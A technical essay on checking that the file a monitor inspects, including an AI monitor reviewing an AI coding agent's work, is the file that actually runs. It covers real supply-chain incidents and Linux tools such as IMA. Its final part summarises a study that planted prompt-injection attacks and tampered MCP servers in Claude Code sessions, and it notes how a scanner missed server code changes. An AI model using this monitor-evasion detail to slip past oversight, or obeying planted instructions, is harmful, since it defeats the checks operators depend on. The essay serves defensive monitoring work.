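# Monitoring the wrong artifact: how to check that the file inspected is the file that runs

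## What a monitor reads and what a machine runs

Most organisations check software before they let it run. A colleague reads a proposed change, a scanner searches a package for known malware, or an AI model reads code that another AI model has written. Each of these is a monitor, which inspects a file (the inspected artifact) and then approves, blocks or flags it. The file that the computer later loads is the executed artifact. The two are often the same, as people tend to assume, but code passes through several tools and services between where people read it and where it runs, and each of them can alter it. This raises the question of "whether the code that you run is actually the code that you scanned", in the words of SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry specification for protecting software along that route.

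Suppose a company uses an AI coding agent, a language model that can write files and run commands, to produce its monthly sales report. The agent writes a Python script, report.py, which needs an outside package, tablekit (an invented name), to lay out its tables. The agent adds tablekit to the project's list of dependencies and asks for permission to run the script. A monitor reads all of report.py, then reads the tablekit code in the public repository where the package's developers keep it. It finds nothing wrong and approves the request.

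### What the machine loads

The agent now installs tablekit and starts the script. Four things reach the machine's memory:

- **The script as it stands at launch.** The monitor read report.py at some earlier moment. If the agent or another program has saved a new version since then, Python loads the new version.
- **The tablekit package from the registry.** A registry is a service that distributes packages; Python's main one is PyPI, and JavaScript's is npm. The installer never visits the repository that the monitor read. It asks PyPI for "tablekit" and receives a wheel, an archive of code ready to install. As Imtiaz and Williams (2022), in *Are your dependencies code reviewed?*, point out, a registry holds its own copy of a package's code, and that copy may differ from the one in the repository.
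- **The packages that tablekit itself needs.** In this case there is one, cellfmt (also invented), which formats numbers. The agent never asked for it by name.
- **The Python interpreter.** This is the program that reads the script and carries it out. A doctored interpreter could do anything it liked with a harmless script.

Projects often have many indirect dependencies. In *How Deep Does Your Dependency Tree Go?*, Arafat (2025) studied 50 popular projects from each of ten ecosystems and found that the Python projects declared an average of 4.2 dependencies, which pulled in another 6.1. For npm, where the count included development tools, the averages were 30.9 and 52.8. *PyPitfall* (2025), which covers 378,573 PyPI packages, reports a much higher figure for Python: 129.6 indirect dependencies per package, compared with 2.6 direct ones. However, it counts the same indirect dependency once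 for every route that leads to it. *Pinning Is Futile* (2025) reports that the median GitHub project using npm has 11 direct and 150 indirect dependencies in production. A monitor that reads every package on a project's own list may therefore read only a small part of the outside code the project uses.

The list of what gets loaded could also extend down through the operating system to the processor's firmware. Nobody checks all of it, and SLSA accepts that some trusted base is unavoidable. A company can decide which layers to check and which to trust, and write that down. In the example, it checks everything down to and including the interpreter and trusts the layers below.

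### Artifacts, builds and the statements people attach to them

An *artifact* is any fixed piece of data, such as report.py, the tablekit wheel or the interpreter's program file. If the agent changes even one character of report.py, it creates a second artifact with the same name.

A *source* is an artifact that has not been modified since someone wrote or reviewed it. The files in tablekit's repository are source. SLSA's definition refers to human authors and reviewers, but a script that an agent wrote can play the same role. Even a ZIP archive of the repository counts as a package under SLSA's definitions, because some process had to make the archive.

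That process is a *build*, which turns source and other inputs into the artifact that people install. When tablekit's maintainers release a version, a build tool gathers files from the repository, adds metadata and packs the wheel. The repository is only one of the inputs that affect the wheel. *Kettle* (Arko and Asad, 2026), which describes a system for building software inside protected hardware, lists the others: dependencies, compilers and similar tools, build scripts, environment variables and the operating system. Python builds are especially flexible because the build tools may execute arbitrary Python code while they make a wheel, as *No Snake Oil* (Dietrich and White, 2026) notes. A wheel can therefore contain code that appears in no file of the repository, even if no one has broken a rule.

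Who builds the package also matters. Debian, a Linux distribution, builds its packages on its own machines. On PyPI and npm, the maintainers build the artifact on a laptop or a hosted service and upload it. The registry then has no authoritative record of how they made it, as Solarin, Kalu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reproducibility is Not Enough*. The registry does keep a mapping from names to artifacts, but that mapping can change. "Tablekit" may refer to one wheel today and another after the next release, so a monitor that approves only the name "tablekit" has not tied its approval to a specific file.

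A *digest*, the output of a cryptographic hash function, avoids the problem with names. SHA-256, for example, turns a file of any size into a string of 256 bits, usually written as 64 hexadecimal characters. The US standards agency NIST calls such functions secure because nobody can feasibly find two different messages with the same digest, or a message that matches a given digest. If the company records the digest of report.py at approval and gets the same digest at launch, it has the same bytes. Digests are ordinarily used this way, to detect whether a message has changed since its digest was generated (Dang, 2012, *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)*).

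A digest does not show what the bytes do, where they came from, or how much two files differ. Changing a timestamp inside the wheel or adding a back door to it would produce a digest unrelated to the original.

A *signature* adds evidence of who vouched for the bytes. The signer uses a private key to compute a value from the file's digest, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly that file. If tablekit's maintainer signs the wheel, the company learns that the maintainer's key was used to sign it, but not whether the wheel matches the repository. A thief who has the key can also produce signatures that pass the check.

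*Build provenance* is a record of where, when, how and from what source someone built an artifact. For tablekit, it might state that a certain build service produced the wheel with a certain digest on 3 May from a certain commit (a saved revision of the repository). An *attestation* is a signed statement about an artifact, tied to it by its digest. Examples include signed provenance and a signed report that a scanner found no malware in the wheel. According to *SoK* (2025), a survey of reproducibility in scripting languages, npm in early 2023 and PyPI in late 2024 began to let maintainers attach attestations that name the source revision and the build script behind a release. These records link the wheel to the repository more closely than a bare signature does, but Arko and Asad observe that a provenance document or a signed checksum, taken alone, proves only that some system made a claim.

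### The condition for approval to cover what runs

Three sets of digests are enough to say precisely what the company wants. Let I be the digests of the artifacts that the monitor inspected and approved. Let D be the digests of artifacts that a trusted process has shown to derive from those in I. Let E be the digests of the artifacts that the machine executed. The approval covers what ran only if

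E ⊆ I ∪ D

which means that every digest in E also appears in I or in D.

In this example, the company has used cellfmt before, and the monitor unpacked and read the same wheel then that the installer fetches now. The company also compiled its own interpreter from source code that the monitor had approved, on a guarded build machine that records digests. Nobody has changed report.py since the monitor read it. The digests below are shortened to their first four characters.

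| Executed file | Digest | In I? | In D? | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| report.py | 3fa1 | Yes, the monitor read these bytes | Not needed | Yes |
| tablekit wheel | b70c | No, the monitor read the repository | No, nobody has tied this wheel to the repository | **No** |
| cellfmt wheel | 91de | Yes, the monitor read these bytes for an earlier project | Not needed | Yes |
| Python interpreter | c582 | No, the monitor read its source code | Yes, the company's build machine recorded the derivation | Yes |

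So E is {3fa1, b70c, 91de, c582}. I holds 3fa1 and 91de, along with the digests of all the source files that the monitor read, and D holds c582. Removing I and D from E leaves b70c, which belongs to the only outside package that the monitor studied for this task. When the monitor read the repository, it added the digests of repository files to I, but the installer fetched none of those files.

The company can repair this in two ways. The monitor can inspect the wheel itself, which puts b70c into I. Or someone can establish that the wheel came from the repository, which puts b70c into D, either by repeating the build and comparing the results or by checking provenance from a build service the company trusts. But if a tampered build tool adds code to the wheel, the wheel still "derives" from approved source in a loose sense. D is therefore useful only if the company has also approved the other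 inputs to the build or decided to trust them without checking.

A wheel is an archive, and Python loads the individual files inside it, so the company could put those files into E instead and check which of them have an identical copy in the repository, as long as I and D also list individual files. *PyRadar* (2024), a study of how to find the right repository for a PyPI package, makes a similar comparison with source distributions, the other format in which PyPI offers packages. It hashes every file in a release and every file in the repository, then lists the files whose hashes occur only in the release, which researchers call phantom files. For tablekit, the comparison might leave the monitor with two or three files that it can read in a minute, instead of a whole wheel.

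An uncovered file is usually not malicious. D contains only what somebody has *shown*, and the tablekit wheel may be a faithful product of its repository that nobody has checked yet. Checking is also hard. Dietrich and White rebuilt thousands of popular Python releases with two automated tools, and only 15.4% of one tool's wheels and 19.1% of the other's matched the published wheel byte for byte. They trace most of the variation to metadata, such as the line that records which version of a build tool made the wheel. A company that treated every uncovered digest as an attack would stop work within the day. An uncovered digest is better treated as a file to which the approval does not yet apply.

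Meeting the condition does not make a run safe either. Suppose a machine loads last year's approved version of tablekit, which has a security hole that the developers have since fixed. The run still meets the condition, because that version's digest stays in I until somebody removes it. The monitor may also have been wrong to approve a file.

### The wrong file, the wrong verdict and the unread file

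Suppose the monitor approves a run of the program, and the company's customer list then turns up on a stranger's server. People will say that the monitor failed, but that could describe quite different events.

The leak may have come from a module in the tablekit wheel that is not in the repository. Someone may have tampered with the maintainer's build, which Solarin and colleagues call a build compromise, or stolen the maintainer's upload credentials and published their own wheel, which they call a publishing compromise. In either case, the monitor read the wrong file, though its judgement of the repository may have been correct.

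The leak may instead have been in report.py, in a line that the monitor read and mistook for routine logging. In this case, the monitor inspected the right file but misjudged it. E is contained in I ∪ D and every digest matches, so hashing or rebuilding would not have helped. This problem is also outside SLSA's scope, so a package can meet all of SLSA's build requirements and still contain careless code.

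In another version of the story, the leak came from cellfmt, which the company had never used before. Nobody at the company had read the package in any form, so there was no verdict on it that could be right or wrong.

A wrong verdict calls for a better monitor, and an unread file calls for more reading. If the monitor read the wrong file, the remedy is to check that file's bytes against those of the file that runs. A company that misdiagnoses the tablekit leak may buy a more capable monitor and point it at the same repository, where it will again find nothing.

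Imtiaz and Williams measured something close to both problems, inspecting the wrong file and leaving changes unread. They examined the latest ten updates of the 1,000 most downloaded packages in each of four registries (npm, PyPI, Crates.io for Rust and RubyGems for Ruby). In 20.1% of the updates they analysed, the registry's copy had at least one phantom file, which a monitor who read only the repository would have missed. Many of these files had ordinary explanations, such as code that a program generates at release time. Only 9.0% of packages had all the changed code in their updates reviewed by someone other than its author. The figures are from 2022, and the evidence of review comes from GitHub, so they may understate review by teams that do it elsewhere. Still, less popular packages would probably do no better.

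Their method also shows where the two problems overlap. They had to leave phantom files out of the review figures, because a file with no history in the repository has no recorded change for a reviewer to have approved. The extra module in the tablekit wheel has no such history either. The monitor read the wrong file, and quite possibly nobody but the attacker had read the module at all. The condition E ⊆ I ∪ D fails for both a swapped file and an unread one, since each leaves a digest outside I ∪ D. To tell them apart, the company has to ask whether anyone inspected a counterpart. For tablekit, it can compare the wheel with a repository. An unread cellfmt has no approved counterpart, and even a perfect rebuild would only tie the wheel to source code that the company has yet to read.

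## Where the inspected and executed files come apart

Between tablekit's repository and the running program, another file can take the place of the approved one at five points:

1. during the build
2. when the maintainers package and publish the release
3. in storage, after the release has gone out
4. when an installer resolves a name to a file
5. when the machine loads the program

A monitor that reads only the repository will usually see the same harmless source in all five cases. But the checks that reveal the swap differ, and one that works well for stored files can be useless against a tampered build.

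### During the build

The best-known case is SolarWinds, whose Orion software many government agencies and large firms used to manage their networks. Attackers got into the company's systems in 2019 and put a program on the machine that built Orion. When the machine compiled Orion, this program replaced one source file with an altered copy, then restored the original once the compiler had finished. SolarWinds signed the result and shipped it in routine updates between March and June 2020, and up to 18,000 customers installed one. The tampering was not discovered until December 2020, when FireEye, a security company that used Orion, traced a theft of its own tools to the update.

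A monitor reading the Orion source code before or after the build would have found nothing wrong, while customers were running a library with a back door. The customers' own checks would not have helped much. The update's signature was genuine because SolarWinds had made it. The update's digest would have matched the one from SolarWinds, because SolarWinds had no clean copy of that release to take a digest from. Compiling the same source on a machine outside the attackers' control and comparing the two results could have exposed the swap, but customers could not do this themselves because they did not have the source.

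The second machine also needs to be independent of the first, which is hard when both run the same tools. In March 2026 attackers compromised Trivy, a scanner that looks for known vulnerabilities and that many companies run inside their build systems. One of them, the file-sharing software company ownCloud, reports in its *Security Notice* (2026) that the attack altered no source code and reached only the systems that produce its client programs and container images (a container image is a program packed together with the operating-system files it needs). The attack came through a monitoring tool, and any scanner that runs beside the build with access to its files can change the output. Two build machines that both ran the compromised version of Trivy could have produced identical but wrong output.

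### When the release is packaged and published

Many older open-source projects publish source archives that contain files missing from the repository. The maintainers generate build scripts and include them in the archive so that users do not have to install the tools that generate them. Linux distributions often build their packages from these archives.

In 2024 someone used the difference between a project's repository and its release archives to hide a back door in xz, a compression program. The remote-login service on some Linux systems also loads xz's library, liblzma. The back door was in version 5.6.0, released on 24 February, and version 5.6.1, released on 9 March. The repository contained the malicious code, disguised as test data, but the build script that used it was only in the release archives.

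Andres Freund, a developer at Microsoft, exposed the back door on 29 March, five weeks after the first bad release. OVHcloud's *Backdoor in xz/liblzma (CVE-2024-3094)* recounts that he had noticed logins on a Debian test system taking about 500 milliseconds longer than usual and investigated. By then, only distributions that adopt new software very quickly had picked up the two versions. The attackers seem to have spent several years working their way into the team of maintainers, so the discovery depended a good deal on luck.

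A monitor reading the xz repository would have seen an ordinary build and some test files that no human can read. Comparing the release archive with the repository would have revealed the extra script among other extra files that were legitimate. To identify it, the monitor would have needed to regenerate those files with the standard tools and look for the one that came out differently. A rebuild would have caught the back door only if it started from the repository. Debian's build machines started from the archive, so they produced a library containing the back door.

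Someone who has stolen a maintainer's upload credentials can skip the project's build and packaging. dYdX, a cryptocurrency exchange, offers packages that let other programs place trades and manage wallets. In early 2026 researchers found five malicious versions, four on npm and one on PyPI. The Hacker News reports that all five stole wallet credentials and that the Python version also let the attacker send commands to any machine that imported the package. dYdX acknowledged the problem after the researchers disclosed it on 28 January, and said the copies on its GitHub page did not contain the malware. OSV's advisory for the Python package, *PYSEC-2026-1* (2026), followed on 6 February and attributes the upload to a compromised PyPI account.

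A monitor that read the GitHub copies of dYdX's packages would have approved them, because those copies didn't contain the malicious code. Comparing lists of file names might not have helped either, because the attackers inserted their code into files the packages already contained, such as account.py. The comparison has to cover the contents of each file.

Other unauthorised uploads leave more obvious traces. On 11 July 2026 an attacker published version 8.14.0 of jscrambler, a tool that developers run while building JavaScript programs, directly to npm. The Hacker News' *Compromised jscrambler 8.14.0 npm Release Drops Rust Infostealer During Install* (2026) reports that the package had two files that version 8.13.0 lacked, and that the repository had no commit, pull request or tag (a label that marks the source of a release) for 8.14.0. The security company Socket flagged the release within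 six minutes, and jscrambler's own staff noticed it within seconds, according to Fortuna's *Security Incident Postmortem*.

A short script can look for a missing tag without reading any code, so the check takes almost no effort. But the result is weak evidence, because honest maintainers sometimes forget to tag a release, and an attacker who can write to the repository can add a tag. Fortuna says the jscrambler attacker had write access.

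A missing attestation is a similar clue. For about eight hours on 17 February 2026, npm offered a version of Cline, an AI coding assistant, that someone had published with a stolen token and altered to install OpenClaw, an autonomous AI agent. Users downloaded it roughly 4,000 times, according to The Hacker News' *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* (2026). Henrik Plate of Endor Labs, a security company, saw the incident as a reason for users to watch for attestations that suddenly stop appearing. But an attestation doesn't guarantee that a package is safe. The malicious TanStack packages of May 2026 carried valid provenance, according to Journal du Net's *Supply chain attack*.

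### In storage after release

A release can be clean on the day it comes out and malicious months later under the same name and version number. This happened to OVHcloud, a French cloud company, on 19 October 2026. Its customers manage their servers with a command-line tool called ovhcloud, which they can download from the tool's GitHub releases page. An attacker took over an account with write access to the repository. In 25 minutes, they deleted the files attached to five existing releases, versions 0.11.0 to 0.15.0, and uploaded replacements that searched the user's disk for passwords and keys. The tampered files were live from 14:47 to 16:21.

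The attacker did not change the source code. Help Net Security's *Info-stealing malware slipped into OVHcloud CLI releases on GitHub* cites researchers who say the attacker compiled the malicious program on a separate workstation. People who built the tool from source or used OVHcloud's container image got a clean copy. OVHcloud's chief executive, Octave Klaba, said that the company's automated build and tests, which include a search for known vulnerabilities, were not affected. That is true, but those tests examine only what OVHcloud's own pipeline builds, and the attacker's files never went through it.

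A customer discovered the swap because their automated builds downloaded the tool's archive for Linux on ARM processors and compared its SHA-256 digest with a value recorded earlier. When the attacker replaced the archive, the builds began to fail, and the customer reported it publicly on the repository, as Clubic's *OVHcloud : un pirate a glissé un logiciel espion dans plusieurs versions* describes. OVHcloud then deleted the files.

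The project also published a file of digests, checksums.txt, so that users could verify their downloads. The attacker replaced this file too, so anyone who followed the usual advice and compared the archive with checksums.txt would have found a match. OVHcloud's official installation script compared no digests. The customer's digest worked because it was stored where the attacker could not reach it and because the customer had recorded it while the clean archive was still up. By contrast, SolarWinds customers could not have recorded a good digest for the updates, because they were only ever offered the bad files.

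Clubic reports two ways to recognise the malicious program. Unlike the genuine tool, it does not print its version number on request, and its build record contains the word "dirty", which the Go compiler adds when the source folder contains uncommitted changes. Both clues depend on the attacker's carelessness. The first also requires the user to run the program, and OVHcloud itself had warned in its advice on xz that running a possibly compromised program is bad practice.

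The installation method and time help identify which machines were affected, but the version number does not. A machine that installed version 0.15.0 at 14:00 had the genuine tool, while one that installed the same version at 15:00 may have had the malware. A software inventory that records only names and versions would list them identically.

OVHcloud traced the problem to a GitHub setting it had left off. The setting makes releases immutable, so nobody can change their files after publication, and the company has since turned it on.

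Researchers discovered another swap in storage without using a stored digest. Version 2.6 of Cemu, a program that runs Nintendo Wii U games on ordinary computers, came out in February 2025. On 7 and 8 May 2026, someone replaced that version's two Linux files. Researchers at Datadog, a monitoring company, were investigating a malicious version of Mistral's Python package when they found the same payload in one of the Cemu files. By then, users had downloaded the two files nearly 22,000 times.

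Datadog Security Labs' *Backdoored Cemu release linked to TanStack and Mistral supply chain campaign* (2026) describes a compromise that left little trace in the repository. The version 2.6 tag still pointed to the same commit, the main branch had no new commits from that period, and nobody had edited the build instructions. GitHub's records of the release files were more useful because they list who uploaded each file and when. Since November 2022, an automated account had uploaded every release file except the two backdoored ones, which came from a long-standing contributor's account. A monitor can run this check even without an earlier digest to compare, though it would reveal less in a project whose maintainers normally upload files by hand.

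### When an installer resolves a name

A monitor reading the repository sees only the name a program asks for, such as "tablekit" or "the latest image", and the file behind that name can change. After the Trivy break-in, for example, the attackers pointed 76 of the 77 version tags of the scanner's GitHub add-on at different code (Eclipse Foundation, *Don't become the next Trivy*).

A package name can be risky even if nobody has registered it yet. Aikido, a security company, searched software documentation for commands that refer to unpublished npm packages. Some of the names are shortened forms of real ones, such as openapi-generator-cli for @openapitools/openapi-generator-cli. If a developer runs such a command through npx, npm's tool for running packages, and the package isn't installed, npx looks for it in the registry, so whoever registers the name first decides what the developer runs.

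Aikido found 128 of these names, which were downloaded 121,539 times in total between July 2025 and January 2026, according to The Hacker News. npm blocks new names that look like misspellings of existing packages, but it doesn't catch these because no existing package has a similar name. A monitor would see a sensible-looking command in a genuine project's instructions, and might well recognise the tool it was meant to run.

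To catch a wrong response from the registry, the company has to record the exact version and digest of what the installer received, and compare them with what the monitor approved. npx also has a setting that makes the command fail when a package is missing instead of downloading it. These records also help after an incident. When attackers tampered with LiteLLM, which connects applications to AI models from different companies, the "latest" tag pointed to malicious images for a time. menow.fr's *LiteLLM 1.107.0 compromis* warns that finding "latest" in a deployment file does not show which image a server started.

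### When the machine loads the program

Even after the right files arrive, a program may load others. Most programs use libraries, which the operating system or interpreter finds by searching a list of folders. In Python, the folder that contains the script normally comes first. If the agent in the sales-report example saves a file named cellfmt.py next to report.py, Python will load that file instead of the cellfmt package that the company approved. The approved package stays on the disk with the correct digest but never runs. Beginners often cause this problem by accident when they give a practice script the name of a standard module such as random.

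Attackers deliberately create mismatches between the file inspected and the file that runs. Help Net Security's *Yoba malware hides in fake desktop versions of ChatGPT and Claude* (2026) describes a campaign that the security company Check Point had followed for two months. Its operator set up GitHub projects offering desktop apps with names such as "GPT-6 Astra" and "Claude Opus". Each download contained a genuine program signed by OpenAI or Anthropic and a malicious library that the program loaded when it started. Neither company's systems had been breached. The library brought in further software, which in this campaign used the victim's computer to mine cryptocurrency.

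For the fake Claude app, a monitor would have found that the main program had a valid signature and that its digest matched the vendor's copy. The monitor has to check every file that the process loads. A list of the loaded libraries and their digests would have included one that is not in any Anthropic release.

A file can also change in place after it is inspected. The agent could rewrite report.py in the interval between inspection and use, which is called the *check-to-use gap*. Recomputing the digest at launch can shorten this gap from hours to a fraction of a second, but it closes the gap completely only if the machine runs the same copy it has just hashed.

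### Innocent mismatches

Most of these substitutions also happen without an attacker. Suppose the company lists "tablekit" as a dependency without a version number. The monitor reads version 2.1 on Monday, the developers release 2.2 on Wednesday, and on Thursday the company sets up a server that installs 2.2. Although nobody has done anything wrong, the server is now running a version that nobody at the company has read.

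Container images change in a similar way. A company usually builds its image on top of someone else's base image, which might contain a Linux system and Python. The build recipe refers to the base image by a tag, and the maintainers move that tag to a new image whenever they fix a security hole. If the company rebuilds from the same recipe next month, the new image will have a different digest even though the company's own code hasn't changed. The company probably wants that change, because the older image still has the security hole.

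Maintainers also regenerate files that they have already published. Homebrew, an installer for Mac software, would not install the game engine Defold because the SHA-256 digest was wrong. A reply in the forum thread *SHA changed on the release [SOLVED]* explained that the project continuously updates the release. Restoring an original program doesn't always restore the digest of the file it comes in. In July 2022, 1Password, which makes a password manager, accidentally put test versions of its command-line tool behind the download links for version 2.5.1. An employee then announced that the original files were back and that the digests should match again. The user slurpee found that the programs were the original ones but that the ZIP archives containing them had new digests, probably because ZIP files store dates. Anyone still checking against the original archive's digest would keep getting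 an alarm about an unchanged program.

Good counts of harmless and malicious mismatches are hard to find, but the harmless ones must be far more common. Dietrich and White showed, for instance, that rebuilding packages mostly produces files that differ from the published ones. Few published packages are malicious. Suppose a company gets 300 mismatches in a year and one of them is an attack. An operator who dismisses all 300 will be right 299 times, and will probably be in the habit of dismissing them well before the attack arrives.

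The habit is easy to find on support forums. In *Update failure for CyberChef (cyberchef) de 10.19.4~ynh1 à 10.20.0~ynh1*, a user could not update a data-conversion tool because the file had the wrong digest. Someone replied that it was "a typical sha256 mismatch" and suggested that the developers had regenerated the file on GitHub. That explanation is likely, but it would have seemed just as likely to an OVHcloud customer on 19 October 2026, who would also have seen different bytes under the same file name and version number.

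A user in another thread, *Passbolt CLI on mac Tahoe*, was more careful. Homebrew had rejected the download of the command-line tool for Passbolt, a password manager, so the user compared the file's checksum with the one on the project's GitHub release page. They matched, so the user concluded that Homebrew's stored checksum was wrong and installed the tool with a different command. This was again probably correct, since packagers do make mistakes. At OVHcloud, a user who followed the same procedure would have installed the malware, because the attacker had also replaced the checksums on the release page.

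The table lists the check that would have exposed each of the main incidents. Each check compares the file that ran with something the attacker did not control at that point.

| Point of substitution | Example | What the monitor saw | Check that catches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build | SolarWinds, 2020 | Clean source code and a genuine signature | Build again from the same source on an independent machine and compare |
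| Packaging | xz, 2024 | A repository with odd test files and no script that used them | Compare the release archive with the repository, and regenerate the extra files |
| Publishing | dYdX, early 2026 | Clean copies on GitHub | Compare the contents of the registry's package with the repository |
| Storage | OVHcloud, 19 October 2026 | An untouched repository and the usual version numbers | Compare with a digest recorded earlier and kept elsewhere; look at who uploaded the file and when |
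| Name resolution | Unpublished npm names in documentation | A sensible-looking command | Record the version and digest that the installer received and compare them with the approved ones |
| Loading | Fake ChatGPT and Claude apps, 2026 | A genuine, signed main program | List every file the process loads and compare each digest with the vendor's release |

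## Finding out which bytes ran

The company in the sales-report example has a record of what its monitor approved. It now needs E, the digests of the files that the machine executed. It is safer to start from the running process and work back to the files it loaded, because working forward from the repository would mean assuming that nobody swapped a file along the way.

The command that started a process is poor evidence of which bytes ran. "python report.py" names a file, but it doesn't show what the file contained that day, which modules it imported or what it downloaded while running. A command line can also be misleading. *Integrity Policy Enforcement (IPE)*, in the Linux kernel documentation, includes a sample log entry whose command line, decoded from hexadecimal, is "python3 test/main.py -n". By itself, that would suggest that Python had run a script. According to the same entry,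 the running program was a copy of ld-linux.so, Linux's library loader, in a temporary folder, and it was trying to load a C library from a folder called /deny.

### From the process back to its files

The details below are for Linux, but the steps are the same on other systems.

1. Identify the process and its children. Linux gives every process a number and a folder of information under /proc. A script can start other programs, and many of these finish within milliseconds, so the company needs a recorder that is already running when the script starts. With a coding agent, it should be running before the agent opens the project. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, describes a flaw, since fixed, in Anthropic's Claude Code. If a user started it in an untrusted folder, it could run the project's code before the user had agreed to trust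 it.

2. Resolve each path to the file that the process opened. Whoever starts a script can change the list of folders that the system searches for programs and libraries. They can also use a setting called LD_PRELOAD to load an extra library first, a risk that the Linux kernel documentation's *Executability check* (2024) mentions. A symbolic link redirects one path to another, and someone can change where it leads. Inside a container, /app/report.py is usually a different file from /app/report.py on the host, and a file in an upper layer of the container hides any file at the same path in the layers below. For the main program, the "exe" link in the process's /proc folder leads to the file that the process started from, even if someone has since put another file at the old path.

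3. List the libraries and modules that the process loaded. The "maps" file in the same folder lists the compiled libraries in the process's memory. It doesn't list modules written in Python, because Python reads those files and then closes them. Python has its own table of imported modules, normally with their paths, but any code in the process can edit that table. A separate log of the files that the process opened is a useful cross-check.

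4. Hash each file as loaded. If the company hashes report.py ten minutes after the run, it gets the digest of whatever is there ten minutes after the run. It can have the kernel compute the digest when the file loads, or run everything from a read-only copy and hash that copy later. A program that does its own checking should check the file it has already opened, as the Linux kernel documentation advises, because the path may lead to another file a moment later. Some file systems need more care. With FUSE, an ordinary program supplies the contents of files, and the IMA documentation's *IMA Policy* warns that a process may read different contents from those presented when it opened the file.

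5. Compare these digests with the ones stored beside the monitor's verdicts. Both lists have to use the same hash function and cover the same kind of object, either whole wheels or the files inside them. Linux can also log digests from a feature called fs-verity in place of ordinary file hashes, as the Linux kernel documentation's *ima policy* describes, and those won't match a list of plain SHA-256 digests.

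Interpreters complicate the fourth step. To save time, Python and some other interpreters compile source code once and store the result, which they may load on later runs instead of the readable source. Python normally checks that the stored copy is up to date, but this check is meant to detect ordinary edits and doesn't prove that the copy came from that source. If a package arrives with compiled copies, the monitor may therefore inspect source that differs from the code that runs. The company should discard the supplied copies and recompile from the source that the monitor inspected. If a package has compiled files without any source, the monitor has to inspect the compiled files.

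### Ways to record execution

The /proc folder disappears when the process ends, so the company needs a log. The Linux audit system can record each program start and each opened file, along with the user and the process number. Its ordinary entries identify a file by path, device and inode (the number the file system uses to track it). All three stay the same when someone edits the file in place, so the entries can't show which version of report.py ran.

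Kernel tracing gives more detail. Tools such as strace record system calls, the requests a program makes to the kernel to open a file, start another program or connect to a network. A trace can show a temporary file that existed for half a second. But it normally contains only names and events, so the company still needs a digest for each file.

Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) computes those digests. The IMA documentation's *IMA and EVM Concepts* describes how the kernel hashes a file when a process first accesses it and adds the result to a measurement log. IMA can also block files with the wrong digest, but logging alone is enough for finding out what ran. On machines with a TPM, a security chip, the kernel also updates a register in the chip for each entry:

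new value = H(old value ‖ digest of the entry)

H is a hash function and ‖ joins the two values. Software can't set the register to a value of its choice. If someone deletes or changes an entry, the remaining log no longer produces the value in the chip. A second machine can detect this by getting a signed copy of the register from the chip and repeating the calculation. An attacker who controls the kernel can still prevent new entries, but can't secretly remove old ones.

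IMA doesn't measure a file again if it has already logged the same hash, so the measurement log shows that the file loaded at some point since the machine started, but not every run. IMA can also write hashes to the ordinary audit log, where each entry includes the process ID, the user and the command. These entries make it easier to connect a file to a run, but the TPM doesn't protect them. No built-in policy turns on this audit logging, so the company has to write its own rules.

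Whether IMA logs Python code depends on the rules chosen. Its built-in "tcb" policy covers programs that the kernel executes, libraries that processes map into memory as code, and files that the administrator account reads. If an ordinary account runs "python report.py", the interpreter and its compiled libraries appear in the log. The script and the parts of tablekit written in Python do not, because the interpreter only reads them. The company could mistake this log for a complete record, although it lacks nearly all the code that the monitor was asked to approve. The policy also skips tmpfs, a memory-based file system that many Linux machines use for temporary files.

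The company can fix the first problem with a rule that covers every file the agent's account reads. The log will be longer, but probably still manageable. The IMA documentation says that each entry takes up to 300 bytes and that a log may grow to 100,000 entries, which would be about 30 megabytes. The company should leave out files that change constantly, such as databases, because they can produce millions of entries. Newer versions of Linux also let an interpreter have the kernel check a script before running it, but each interpreter needs its own code to request the check.

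Container runtimes, the programs that start and manage containers, can report the digest of the image behind each container. The digest is good evidence of which files the container started with, but it doesn't change if the agent then installs tablekit inside the running container.

| Method | What it records | What it misses | Who could alter the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit log | Program starts and opened files, with user and process | File contents | The machine's administrator, unless another machine receives the entries immediately |
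| Kernel tracing | The system calls that the tracer watches | File contents and any calls it doesn't watch | Anyone who controls the tracer or can write to its output file |
| IMA | Digests of the files that its rules cover | Scripts, under the usual rules; changes in memory after loading | For the measurement log, nobody unnoticed if a second machine checks it against the TPM; for audit entries, the administrator |
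| Container runtime | The image digest | Files added or changed after the start, and folders shared from the host | The host's administrator |

All four have trouble with code that never exists as a file. Many legitimate programs generate machine code in memory to run faster. In one sample entry in the Linux kernel documentation, a program asked for executable memory with no file behind it, and the path, device and inode all appear as question marks. A script can also download text and pass it straight to the interpreter. A trace may then show the network connection, but there's no file to hash. If report.py sends its figures to a web service for currency conversion, the company's machine has no record of the code that the service runs.

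### A test with AI agents

There is little research on such records for AI agents. Of the 39 papers on execution security that Rashidi reviewed, only one was mainly about recording and auditing what agents execute. King, Zhang and colleagues have since tested whether system calls can reveal attacks that are hard to see in an agent's messages (*On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, 2026).

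The researchers recorded 4,047 sessions of Claude Code running the model Claude Haiku 4.5. Each session ran in a new container, where strace logged 15 types of system call and followed every child process. They also saved the agent's transcript and the list of tools available to it. In some sessions they planted an attack in a file, a web page, the user's own request or a tool server (a program that gives an agent extra tools through the Model Context Protocol, or MCP). An attack "fired" if the records showed its effect, which happened in 1,358 sessions. Another 1,225 sessions contained no attack, and in 1,002 the attack was present but the agent never used the affected tool.

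For comparison, they tried Cisco's mcp-scanner, which runs before deployment and searches tool descriptions for known attack patterns. It caught 15.9% of the 731 attacks that fired through tampered servers. It also flagged 16.3% of the sessions in which no attack fired, so its warnings were almost useless for telling which sessions were attacks. In the whole study, 51% of sessions had no such server to scan.

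The scanner's main problem was that it inspected the wrong artifact. Of the 82 malicious server versions, 52 changed the server's code and left the tool descriptions unchanged. Better patterns would not have exposed those 52, because the scanner read the descriptions instead of the code that the machine ran. The false-alarm figure is a little unfair to the scanner, because the researchers counted a warning about a tampered server as false if the agent never used the tampered tool, even though the warning was correct about the server.

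Detectors that used records from the session did much better on the same tampered-server sessions:

| Detector | Evidence | Attacks caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco mcp-scanner | Tool descriptions | 15.9% | 16.3% |
| XGBoost, a set of decision trees | System calls, transcript and tool descriptions | 92.2% | 3.8% |
| TabPFN, a pretrained model for tables of data | System calls, transcript and tool descriptions | 91.7% | 4.0% |
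| Qwen3-80B, a language model given labelled examples | System calls, transcript and tool descriptions | 73.2% | 7.3% |
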